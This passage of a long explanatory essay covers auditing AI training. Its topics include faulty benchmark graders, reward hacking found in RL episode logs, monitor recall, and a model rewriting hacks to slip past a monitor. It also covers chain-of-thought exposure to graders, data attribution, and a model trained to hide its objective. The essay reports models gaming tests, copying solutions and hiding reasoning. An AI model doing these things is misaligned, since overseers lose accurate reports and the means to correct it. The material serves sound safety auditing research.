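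The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 often failed. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the full benchmark would be faulty. Checking problems that models fail is a good way to find overly strict tests, but it tends to miss loose ones, which make problems easier to pass. OpenAI and Rajan therefore found mostly opposite faults in the same benchmark. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the model's chain of thought mentioned release notes that described the missing detail.

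OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. LLM agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). The engineers chose loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so both totals could be too low.

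Leading models had passed up to 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Loose tests, memorized solutions and lucky guesses could all have contributed. The benchmark's maintainers later spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 tasks. Even so, when Rajan tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 tasks from the repaired version, the attempt succeeded on 23.

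Errors in reference answers are harder to notice because the grader looks consistent. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems written and vetted by experts for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* later reported that, after human review, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

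Epoch AI had already found a faulty grader in January 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch re-graded the models' old answers to one problem and gave credit for the correct ones. It could do this because it had kept the answers. Re-grading can't fix a training run in the same way, because the model has already learned from the wrong rewards.

According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news digest Backlist, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. That is reassuring only when such problems are used to compare models rather than train them.

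### How much harm faulty graders do

The most direct evidence that loose graders hold models back comes from Liu and colleagues. An LLM strengthened the grading for 4,889 tasks whose tests the earlier check had found too loose. They then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones, and kept everything else the same.

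After 200 steps, the model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with weaker tests never exceeded 55.5%, even after 350 steps. It had started at about 47%, so training with weaker tests still helped. But its training results were misleading. By step 250, it appeared to have mastered 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other model, which did better on new problems.

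The result has weaknesses. Most comparisons in the study used one run per setting, and similar runs could differ by about two points. The benchmark used to measure progress also has faulty tests, and the experiment can't show which shortcuts the first model learned. Still, the model with stronger tests scored higher at every point where the two could be compared.

Zhang found almost no harm from weaker tests in an experiment that chose its main analysis in advance. Small models were trained on 250 short Python problems, with a grader that used either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred extra tests. After 400 steps and five runs per version, the models trained with extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was 0.75 points. The weaker tests raised rewards during training by 8.4 points without a matching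 change in ability.

Lower coding scores may not be the worst harm. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which Rajan and Zhang both cite, found that when models learned reward hacking in coding environments used for real training, their misconduct spread beyond those tasks. Neither the Arctic-SWE comparison nor Zhang's experiment tested for this, so a small difference in coding scores doesn't rule it out.

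### Why the experiments disagree

An LLM had judged the tests too loose for every task in the Arctic-SWE comparison, while only 77 of Zhang's 250 problems had a measurable leak. Zhang's stricter grader was also less accurate than it looked. Only about 48% of the wrong answers that the original tests seemed to accept were confirmed as wrong, and many of the rest had been marked wrong because of faults in the extra tests. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect graders, which would tend to shrink the difference between them.

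The kind of shortcut probably matters even more, because a shortcut that works on only one problem gives a model little it can use on others. Zhang's models made varied mistakes specific to each problem. Even for the most common mistake, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and training didn't make them more common.

Results differ when a shortcut works everywhere. The model in *The Weakest Link* was even smaller than Zhang's models and trained partly on the same collection of Python problems, but one trick worked on nearly every problem. In another run by Liu and colleagues, the task files accidentally gave the model access to later versions of the software, which contained the reference fix. The model looked there in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and 99% by step 200. Partial fixes may fall between these two extremes.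 If many graders check only the example in the bug description, a model can learn to fix only that example.

Zhang also points out that the wrong programs in that experiment looked like honest attempts. They may therefore be less likely than deliberate cheating to lead to other misconduct, although the experiment didn't test this. Larger models or longer training could also give different results, since a more capable model can find shortcuts that a small one would miss.

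A team that can't repair every grader should start by removing any shortcut that works on many tasks, even if the untrained model rarely uses it. Cost is seldom a good reason to skip the search for shortcuts. Rajan's runs of the SWE-bench attacks and comparisons cost $14.36 in model fees, though preparing the software took additional work. Some faults will still appear only during training, when the model tries something no attacker thought of.

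## Watching what the reward responds to during training

An audit before training tests the graders against the model as it is then. Training changes the model, so a trick that was too rare for the audit to find can become common.

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses a trick that always earns the reward, while ordinary attempts earn it a quarter of the time. An engineer who reads 100 random attempts before training has a 1% chance of seeing the trick. In the simplified model from the emissions example, the ratio of trick attempts to ordinary ones quadruples every round, so the trick makes up 9% of attempts after five rounds and 62% after seven. An engineer who reads another 100 attempts after the fifth round will almost certainly see it. Several small samples spread over a run can find faults that a much larger sample at the start would miss.

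A trick that comes to dominate training can also spread well beyond one task. OpenAI describes a run in which a coding model discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. OpenAI used an LLM to monitor each episode's actions and chain of thought. This monitor was very good at flagging attempts to get round the tests, and did much better than one that read only the actions and outputs.

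### What to record and what to read

The most detailed public account of auditing during a run comes from General Reasoning, a company that trained groups of up to nine cooperating agents in 147 environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team extracted one record per episode, containing every tool result (with its text, reward and metadata), every error, and the reason the episode ended.

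It also helps to record the exact text the grader received, the grader's version, and the version of the model that made the attempt. The text shows what the reward could have depended on, and the versions show when a fault began and which episodes it affected.

Every one to three days, the team ran four kinds of checks on between 10,000 and 100,000 episodes:

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
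| Impossible records | Two final results in one episode, results accepted after the end, or rewards that aren't finite numbers |
| Lost episodes | Environments where software errors end many attempts |
| Signs of known tricks | Commands that read the grader's files or fetch code from outside, and reference answers in the feedback |
| Suspicious scores | Many episodes with exactly the same score, and the three best episodes in each environment |

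The check on scores is especially useful because it can reveal tricks nobody has thought of. In one environment, agents had to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a format for compiled code. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 episodes ended with exactly that score.

For the highest-scoring episodes, the team rebuilt the submitted work and checked what it did. One compiler scored 1,247, when the best legitimate score was 289, because it contained a table of stored outputs for the public test programs. The environment already graded on altered copies of the programs to guard against such tables, but the alterations changed only names and spacing, so the table still matched all 518 copies.

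Tricks that earn ordinary scores don't stand out this way, so someone should also read a random sample from each environment. The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it, which matters because a careless fix can break a grader that works.

### The 305 fixes in Avalon-M1

General Reasoning audited its environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment code repositories during the run. If each environment has its own repository, more than three quarters of the environments needed at least one fix. The table lists the main kinds of fault.

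| Fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Feedback or errors showed the model reference answers, marking criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
| Software failures ended episodes early | 49 |
| Wrong grading, or tasks that nobody could pass | 34 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or results were hidden | 23 |
| Constant or trivial answers earned much of the score | 16 |
| The model handed the work to an existing program | 15 |
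| The model could find the solution in files, code history or online | 14 |
| The model stored answers in a table | 2 |

Each figure counts repositories with at least one fix of that kind. A repository can appear in several rows, so the figures don't add up to 114. They leave out fixes to software that the environments share, and they don't show how many episodes each fault affected.

Many of these faults aren't reward hacks. If an environment crashes and returns a score of zero, training treats the attempt as a failure. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros correlate with what the model was doing, so they bias learning instead of just adding noise. For example, if long calculations often run out of memory, the model may learn to avoid them.

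Models often found another shortcut after a repair. In one set of coding tasks, the model could find the official fix in the software's version history. After the team removed that history, one audit found that the model fetched the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 episodes. Those episodes had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. After each repair to an environment, an auditor should therefore read new episodes from it to check for other ways the model is getting the answer.

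The team reported all of this about its own environments, and a high fault count can reflect careful auditing, poor environments or both. Without a comparison run on the unrepaired environments, we also can't tell from the count how much the fixes improved the model.

### Repeated audits of MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), also a company's account of its own work, describes repeated audits before and during training. Before training, a coding agent attempted each coding task four times. An auditing agent then worked out what a correct solution required and compared its own judgment of each attempt with the reward. Disagreements pointed to tests that were too loose or too strict.

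Another agent searched the environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. Engineers removed what it found and ran the agent again, which tended to expose more. They repeated this until the agent could not find a trick that worked in any environment.

Xiaomi kept auditing episodes during training because the model might find new shortcuts as it changed. For most coding tasks, an LLM grader also compared attempts at the same task. If the grader confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, that attempt received zero reward. The share of confirmed hacks in the logs stayed below 2% throughout training for both models in the series.

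Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 1% share of confirmed hacks would be 250 attempts per step. The grader confirmed a hack and zeroed the reward only when it had evidence of an outside or leaked answer, so other tricks and undetected leaks could still have earned rewards. Because training penalised whatever the grader confirmed, a low share of confirmed hacks could mean that the model had stopped cheating or that it had learned to cheat in ways the grader missed.

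Separate audits also found that models trained without the LLM grader increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed checks to pass tests, while models trained with it made smaller and more precise changes. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget.

### How well a monitor catches known tricks

Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for reward hacks and for conflicts between a task's instructions and its reward. It found and fixed many problems but missed others, and it has not measured how effective these checks are. It also monitored episodes during training.

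Anthropic did measure the recall of one key component of this monitoring by running it on a set of realistic reward hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. The missed hacks mostly resembled ordinary poor work, such as clumsy, incomplete or overconfident attempts. In one case, the instructions had described the behaviour as permissible.

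The 90% is a share of the hacks tested, not of the episodes that contain them. A monitor that flags a third of the episodes with a given hack may be good enough to alert engineers to it, but not to remove every such episode from the training data. The test also can't show how many new kinds of hack the monitor would miss.

Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite detected hacks so that they were harder to spot. With one attempt per hack, detection rates fell by 1–60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below it.

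Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't use the monitor's verdicts as a reward. A company that did would be running a similar search during training, since the model would get a higher reward whenever a hack escaped detection. It is safer to use the monitor to find faulty environments and then repair them. Xiaomi did this too, but it also gave confirmed hacks zero reward, which carries more risk of training the model to evade detection.

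Monitoring can detect a problem without showing how serious it is. During Mythos Preview's training, it revealed reward hacking loosely similar to the reckless behaviour that staff later saw in use. Anthropic was unsure how this behaviour would carry over to real work, and says it did not know how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally.

A monitor that reads only text can also miss what the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes periodically sampling training episodes and measuring internal signals associated with ideas such as cheating and deception. The software flagged an episode if a signal exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. An LLM then grouped and filtered the flagged episodes, and people read the most worrying ones. Their findings included solutions built around a narrow test case instead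 of the behaviour the task required.

### When graders could read the model's reasoning

Monitors are more useful if the chain of thought shows what the model is doing. This is less likely if the reward depends on the chain of thought.

Suppose the emissions model writes, "I can't read this table, so I'll list every figure," and then does so. A monitor can catch this easily. But if the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score because of that sentence, the model can raise its reward either by no longer listing every figure or by writing something more reassuring before it lists them. In the second case, the bad behaviour continues, but the monitor can no longer see evidence of it in the reasoning.

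Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward during RL, but errors have exposed it several times:

| Model | Share of episodes exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% |

In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 disclosed the smallest fault, which mostly affected the later parts of training. Every case involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. In April, Anthropic disclosed the much larger fault in its risk report on Mythos Preview. The code that calculated rewards could read the chain of thought in three kinds of environments: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. In some cases, the reasoning also reached models trained on preferences. Anthropic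 gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview and says the same error affected the training of the other two models.

The problem had returned on a smaller scale by May, when Anthropic reported that technical errors had exposed about 0.1% of episodes in the training of Opus 4.8.

After the April disclosure, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds an older case, Claude Opus 4, which seems to have been caused by confusion about whether to avoid this kind of training at all. It speculates that the 8% fault happened because many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier error in Opus 4.6 to prevent a repeat.

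Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that readability was not a top priority. The damage could still carry over to later models, because developers use reasoning written by one model to start training the next. Anthropic says the exposure may plausibly have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down, but it doesn't know how much.

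### Changing only the reasoning

There is a direct test for this fault. Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, changing the chain of thought and nothing else, and seeing whether the reward changes. In practice, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Take a sample of recorded episodes from every environment, including some from late in training.
2. Score each unchanged episode twice, using the same software as in training, to see how much its reward varies by chance.
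3. Replace the reasoning with blank text, with reasoning from another episode, and with a confession of cheating. Leave the actions and the answer as they were.
4. Score these versions and compare the rewards.

If the grader is ordinary code that always gives the same score to the same input, any change in the reward proves that the reasoning affects it. An LLM grader may score the same input differently each time, so the engineer has to compare averages. If its scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point from run to run, he would need about 1,600 pairs of scores for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points, and about 160,000 pairs for a shift of 0.01. The test can therefore find a strong influence quickly but can't rule out a very weak one. Using the confession helps because it should shift the score more than a subtle change would.

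The engineer can also put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in everything that reaches the grader. This can reveal that the grader sees the reasoning even when that barely affects the score, but it fails if another program summarises the reasoning first. Both tests are worth running whenever someone adds or changes an environment.

Reading the grader's input also works if the fault is common. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random inputs would probably have caught the 8% fault, provided the reader knew that the reasoning should not have been visible. The fault below 0.01% would have been much harder to find, which is a reason to sample the end of training more heavily. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger fault would take a few hours of work, and that a process to catch such faults before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's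 guesses, but even several times that effort would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

### Did the exposure do harm at OpenAI?

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when reasoning was exposed to the reward, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the same mistake. LLM graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

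OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* sets out the evidence:

- **Effect on the grader.** A grader that could read the reasoning agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly.
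- **Effect on the model.** A score for how well monitors can use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found the score unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Deliberate exposure.** In separate experiments, OpenAI rewarded certain properties of the reasoning on purpose, and the amounts of training it tried were not enough to change them. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had.

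The reviewer accepts that this rules out a large effect, but mainly objects that all three checks could have missed a small one. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of episodes, so the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of them. The run was also so long that a weak influence had many chances to act. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). If so, an effect on 1% of the exposed episodes would cover 1.5 billion tokens.

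Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, or 15 in every million episodes overall, and the grader lowered its score each time. Training might teach the model to stop mentioning this without changing the rest of its reasoning or the monitoring score. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and different properties may change at different speeds.

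Even in this example, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because the model would have learned only to leave out its goals. Developers would lose an early warning that the model had bad goals, but they could still monitor much of what it did.

Despite these objections, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the exposure had raised, and puts the chance that the models learned to hide bad goals, or something similar, at perhaps 3%. This conclusion requires some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer says the evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting only favourable results. OpenAI did share a draft before publication and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

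The review also warns against focusing only on this fault. Training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and a model can pick up misleading habits from the reasoning of earlier models. The test that changes only the reasoning would find neither problem.

In Anthropic's follow-up tests on Opus 4.8, researchers told the model to follow simple rules in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. It often failed, which suggests that it would have trouble hiding things there on purpose. On maths and physics questions, its reasoning revealed the method it used about as often as other recent Claude models' reasoning did. These results are reassuring, but like OpenAI's score, the tests could miss a habit of leaving out one rare kind of thought.

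Models' ability to control their reasoning peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two of the three models affected by the 8% fault. The pattern fits the worry that exposure teaches models to manage what they write, but it isn't strong evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

### When to stop a run

Most faults don't justify stopping all training. The response should depend on how far the fault has spread and whether training has already reinforced it:

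| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Software errors produce false zeros | Discard those episodes and repair the environment |
| A trick works in one environment | Suspend that environment, repair it and read new episodes |
| The same trick works in many environments | Stop the run and return to a copy of the model saved before the trick spread |
| A grader can read the chain of thought | Suspend every affected environment and measure the effect on rewards |
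| Reward rises while scores on an independent test fall | Pause and find out which part of the reward is rising |

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises looking first at the separate components of the reward and at the model's behaviour when this happens. A combined score can rise because the model gets better at an easy component, such as formatting, while getting worse at the task.

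The independent test has to be large enough to trust. Verma also reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and about four with 500. A team using the smaller test could stop a healthy run because of a chance drop in the score, or miss a real decline.

The team should set the limits before training begins, because it will be tempted to relax them once stopping means losing weeks of work. The limits should also allow for the tricks the monitor misses. If the monitor catches half of the episodes that contain a trick and raises no false alarms, a team that wants to act when 2% of episodes contain one should act when the monitor flags 1%.

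Returning to an earlier copy of the model works only if the team has saved copies often enough and can tell when the trick first appeared. The model may have been using the trick for some time before anyone noticed, so the team should search the stored episodes for the earliest example. They should then go back to a copy saved well before that example, because the search may have missed a few earlier ones.

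## Tracing a model's odd behaviour back to its cause

Some faults get past every check on labels, data, graders and episodes, and people first notice them in the finished model's answers. The auditor then has to work backwards from the behaviour to whatever taught it:

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough for a program to count it.
2. Find when the count rose, and for which users, settings or topics.
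3. List the data, rewards and instructions that changed at about that time.
4. Test each suspect, changing as little else as possible.
5. Remove the cause, retrain, and count again.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that included most of these steps, after several of the company's models began habitually using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

### Counting goblins

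In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Goblins belong in a fantasy story, so a count like this needs to be compared with a baseline from the same kind of writing, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends. The paper defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. OpenAI later found that the habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

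Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word also takes a large sample. Suppose one in 10,000 of the old model's responses mentions a goblin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 175% rise in the new model, an auditor needs about 100,000 responses from each, which would contain roughly 10 and 27 mentions. A script can search that many responses in minutes, but nobody would notice the change by reading a few hundred.

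The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to treat the world as strange. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

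If an internet trend had caused the goblin mentions, they would have been spread more evenly. The Nerdy instructions could explain part of the concentration without any fault in training, but they could not explain the third of mentions that came from responses without those instructions.

### From the reward to the next model

Because mentions of goblins and gremlins kept rising from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

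OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, so readers can't judge how easily chance could explain the result. A reward with no preference would favour goblins in at least 16 out of 21 datasets about 1% of the time, but would almost never do so in 160 out of 210. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences in topic, but answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Swapping "goblin" for a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would show how much the word itself affects the score.

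The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without those instructions. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can spread, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as examples for further training. The model is then trained on more examples that mention goblins, and it mentions them more often. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many that contained the two words. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from RL.

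OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop confirms that the personality setting was producing many of the mentions, but it gives little evidence about the reward, since retiring a personality only removes an instruction. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words.

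Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant.

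The published case lacks the last step, because OpenAI reported no results from a model trained without the reward and the creature examples. OpenAI also removed both at once, so a later drop in mentions of goblins couldn't show which one mattered more.

### Why nobody stopped it in November

A paired test of the reward model would have caught the fault only if somebody had thought to test for goblins. A broader check doesn't require anyone to guess the word first. For each task, a program can split the answers into high-scoring and low-scoring halves and list the words that are more common in the high-scoring half. If it tests 20,000 words at the usual 5% level, about 1,000 will look favoured by chance, so the auditor should start with the largest differences and confirm them on new answers. The same program could compare the next model's example answers with those used for the previous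 model. Reading episodes would probably not have helped, because a single goblin in an answer looks like a joke.

OpenAI had a warning in November but says the goblins did not look especially alarming at the time. No test score had dropped, and a single goblin could be charming. Leaving them alone was sensible if the only harm was a few unwanted goblins.

But the rise also meant that something in training was favouring a habit nobody had chosen. An investigation might have found a more serious problem than the goblins, and the next model was going to pick up the habit. The account doesn't say when GPT-5.5's training began, so we can't tell whether an investigation in November would have been early enough to prevent that. A sensible rule would let a harmless oddity stay in the product but require someone to find its cause before another model learns from the outputs.

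### Scoring training examples by their influence

Goblins are easy to search for, but many faults have no telltale word, so an auditor may not know which of several million examples to suspect. *Training-data attribution* methods score each example by how much it contributed to a given output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Searching the data for text that matches the output detects memorised passages, while methods based on gradients can find influential examples with quite different wording.

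The best-known gradient method, the *influence function*, estimates what would happen if the model trained again without one example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training example z for an output z′ as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example z, a list showing how the loss on z would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly. ∇L(z′) is the gradient for the output z′. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains each parameter, since removing an example will hardly move a tightly constrained one. A large positive score means that the output would become less likely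 without the example.

Suppose 100 labellers read the same emissions figure, and 99 enter 500 while one enters 600 by mistake. A model with a single parameter learns the average, 501. Its loss on a label is half the squared difference between the label and the parameter. The auditor wants to know which labels are moving the model towards 600. The wrong label and the output 600 both have a gradient of 501 − 600 = −99. H is 1, so the wrong label scores 99 × 99 = 9,801, while each correct label scores −99. Dividing a label's score by the number of labels gives the predicted change in the loss on 600 if that label is removed, which is about 98 for the wrong label. Retraining without the wrong label lowers the average to 500 and raises the loss on 600 by 99.5, very close to the estimate.

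A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, far too many to calculate or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods that avoid this calculation. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares compressed gradients. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from correlations among those gradients, and K-FAC estimates it layer by layer from much smaller tables.

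The formula also relies on assumptions that don't hold for large models. It assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections change what the score estimates. Considering the removal of only one example at a time may also miss causes that many examples share. If a model learns the same mistake from 900 tables with the same confusing heading, removing any one table won't prevent the mistake, so each table may get a low score.

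### Do the scores find the responsible data?

To test the scores, researchers need to know which data caused the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues trained two small models, one on a full training set and one on the same set without any sentences containing a particular grammatical feature or fact. They looked at cases that only the model with the full data got right, and checked whether the scores were highest for the removed sentences. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact, and the results varied with the method and the task.

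In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that it could have learned them only from the researchers' own documents. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the recall of TRAK, a well-known gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%, while that of EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, partly because the functions had unusual names.

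They traced much of the failure to two details. Most methods average the score over a whole document, although only a few words carry the fact. The usual loss also gives a word almost no gradient once the model predicts it confidently. If the model gives the word a probability p, then

usual gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

where the log-odds gradient comes from a different loss that doesn't shrink with confidence. At a probability of 99%, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the other. A thoroughly learned fault can therefore leave almost no trace in the scores. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The improvement was largest on data that Yu and colleagues had designed themselves, though the change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark.

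Attribution is harder still in RL. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving some early episodes a bonus reward. In a closely matched earlier set-up, removing the bonus episodes and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random episodes had no effect, showing that the cause was in the data. But ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did as well as or better than the best attribution method in two of three runs, because the attribution methods had mostly found the steps where the model was learning anything at all.

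*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on several practical tasks, and no method came first on all of them. An auditor should use the attribution scores to list suspect training examples, compare that list with the results of a keyword search and a ranking by gradient size, and then retrain the model to test whether the suspect examples caused the behaviour.

### An accidental fault confirmed by retraining

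Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out the step missing from the goblin case. They studied OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. After training on preference pairs, the model complied with a harmful request about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but refused the same request without the addition. Ordinary safety tests missed this because they use harmful requests on their own.

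Their method compares activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. For each of 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They did the same for the model's new and old responses to a sample of user requests, then grouped the requests and pairs whose differences pointed in similar directions. Although nobody had set the program to look for harmful compliance, one group contained harmful requests that the model had started to obey, together with pairs in which the preferred answer was harmful and the rejected one was a refusal.

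The developers had generated answers with 20 language models, scored them with GPT-4o, and marked the highest-scoring answer as preferred. The mislabelled pairs therefore look like false accepts by an LLM judge. An auditor could have found some of them before training by reading a sample of pairs in which exactly one answer was a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all the pairs by similarity to the unwanted behaviour and retrained the model. Removing the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. Removing or swapping pairs chosen by a gradient method or an LLM judge worked less well, so the improvement depended on which pairs were changed, not only on how many. Ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The study tested only one behaviour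 this thoroughly, because every test required a full round of preference training.

### The hidden-objective game

In these cases, somebody had already noticed a symptom or could compare the model with an earlier copy. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test whether auditors can find a fault when they know only that there may be one. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover what it was.

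The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, who later built the public replication, the model first read invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes or film recommendations at the end of an answer. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, and then not to reveal its objective when questioned. The trainers left five biases out of the exploitation training to see whether the model would exploit those too. In the replication it did, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a list of habits.

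The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools that examine a model's internal workings, and searches of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the objective, but their success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed, and an outside auditor who can only chat with a model is in much the same position.

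Two of the sampling tricks in the original study are easy to copy. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. In the other, the auditor starts a text about "the assistant" and lets the model continue it, which worked in 11.4%. Both almost always failed on the replication after the training against questioning. Each was tried only 100 times there, which is too few to rule out a success rate of 1.2%, so the first trick may have worked as well as in the original study. The drop from 11.4% is real, so a trick that exposes one model may not work on another with the same objective.

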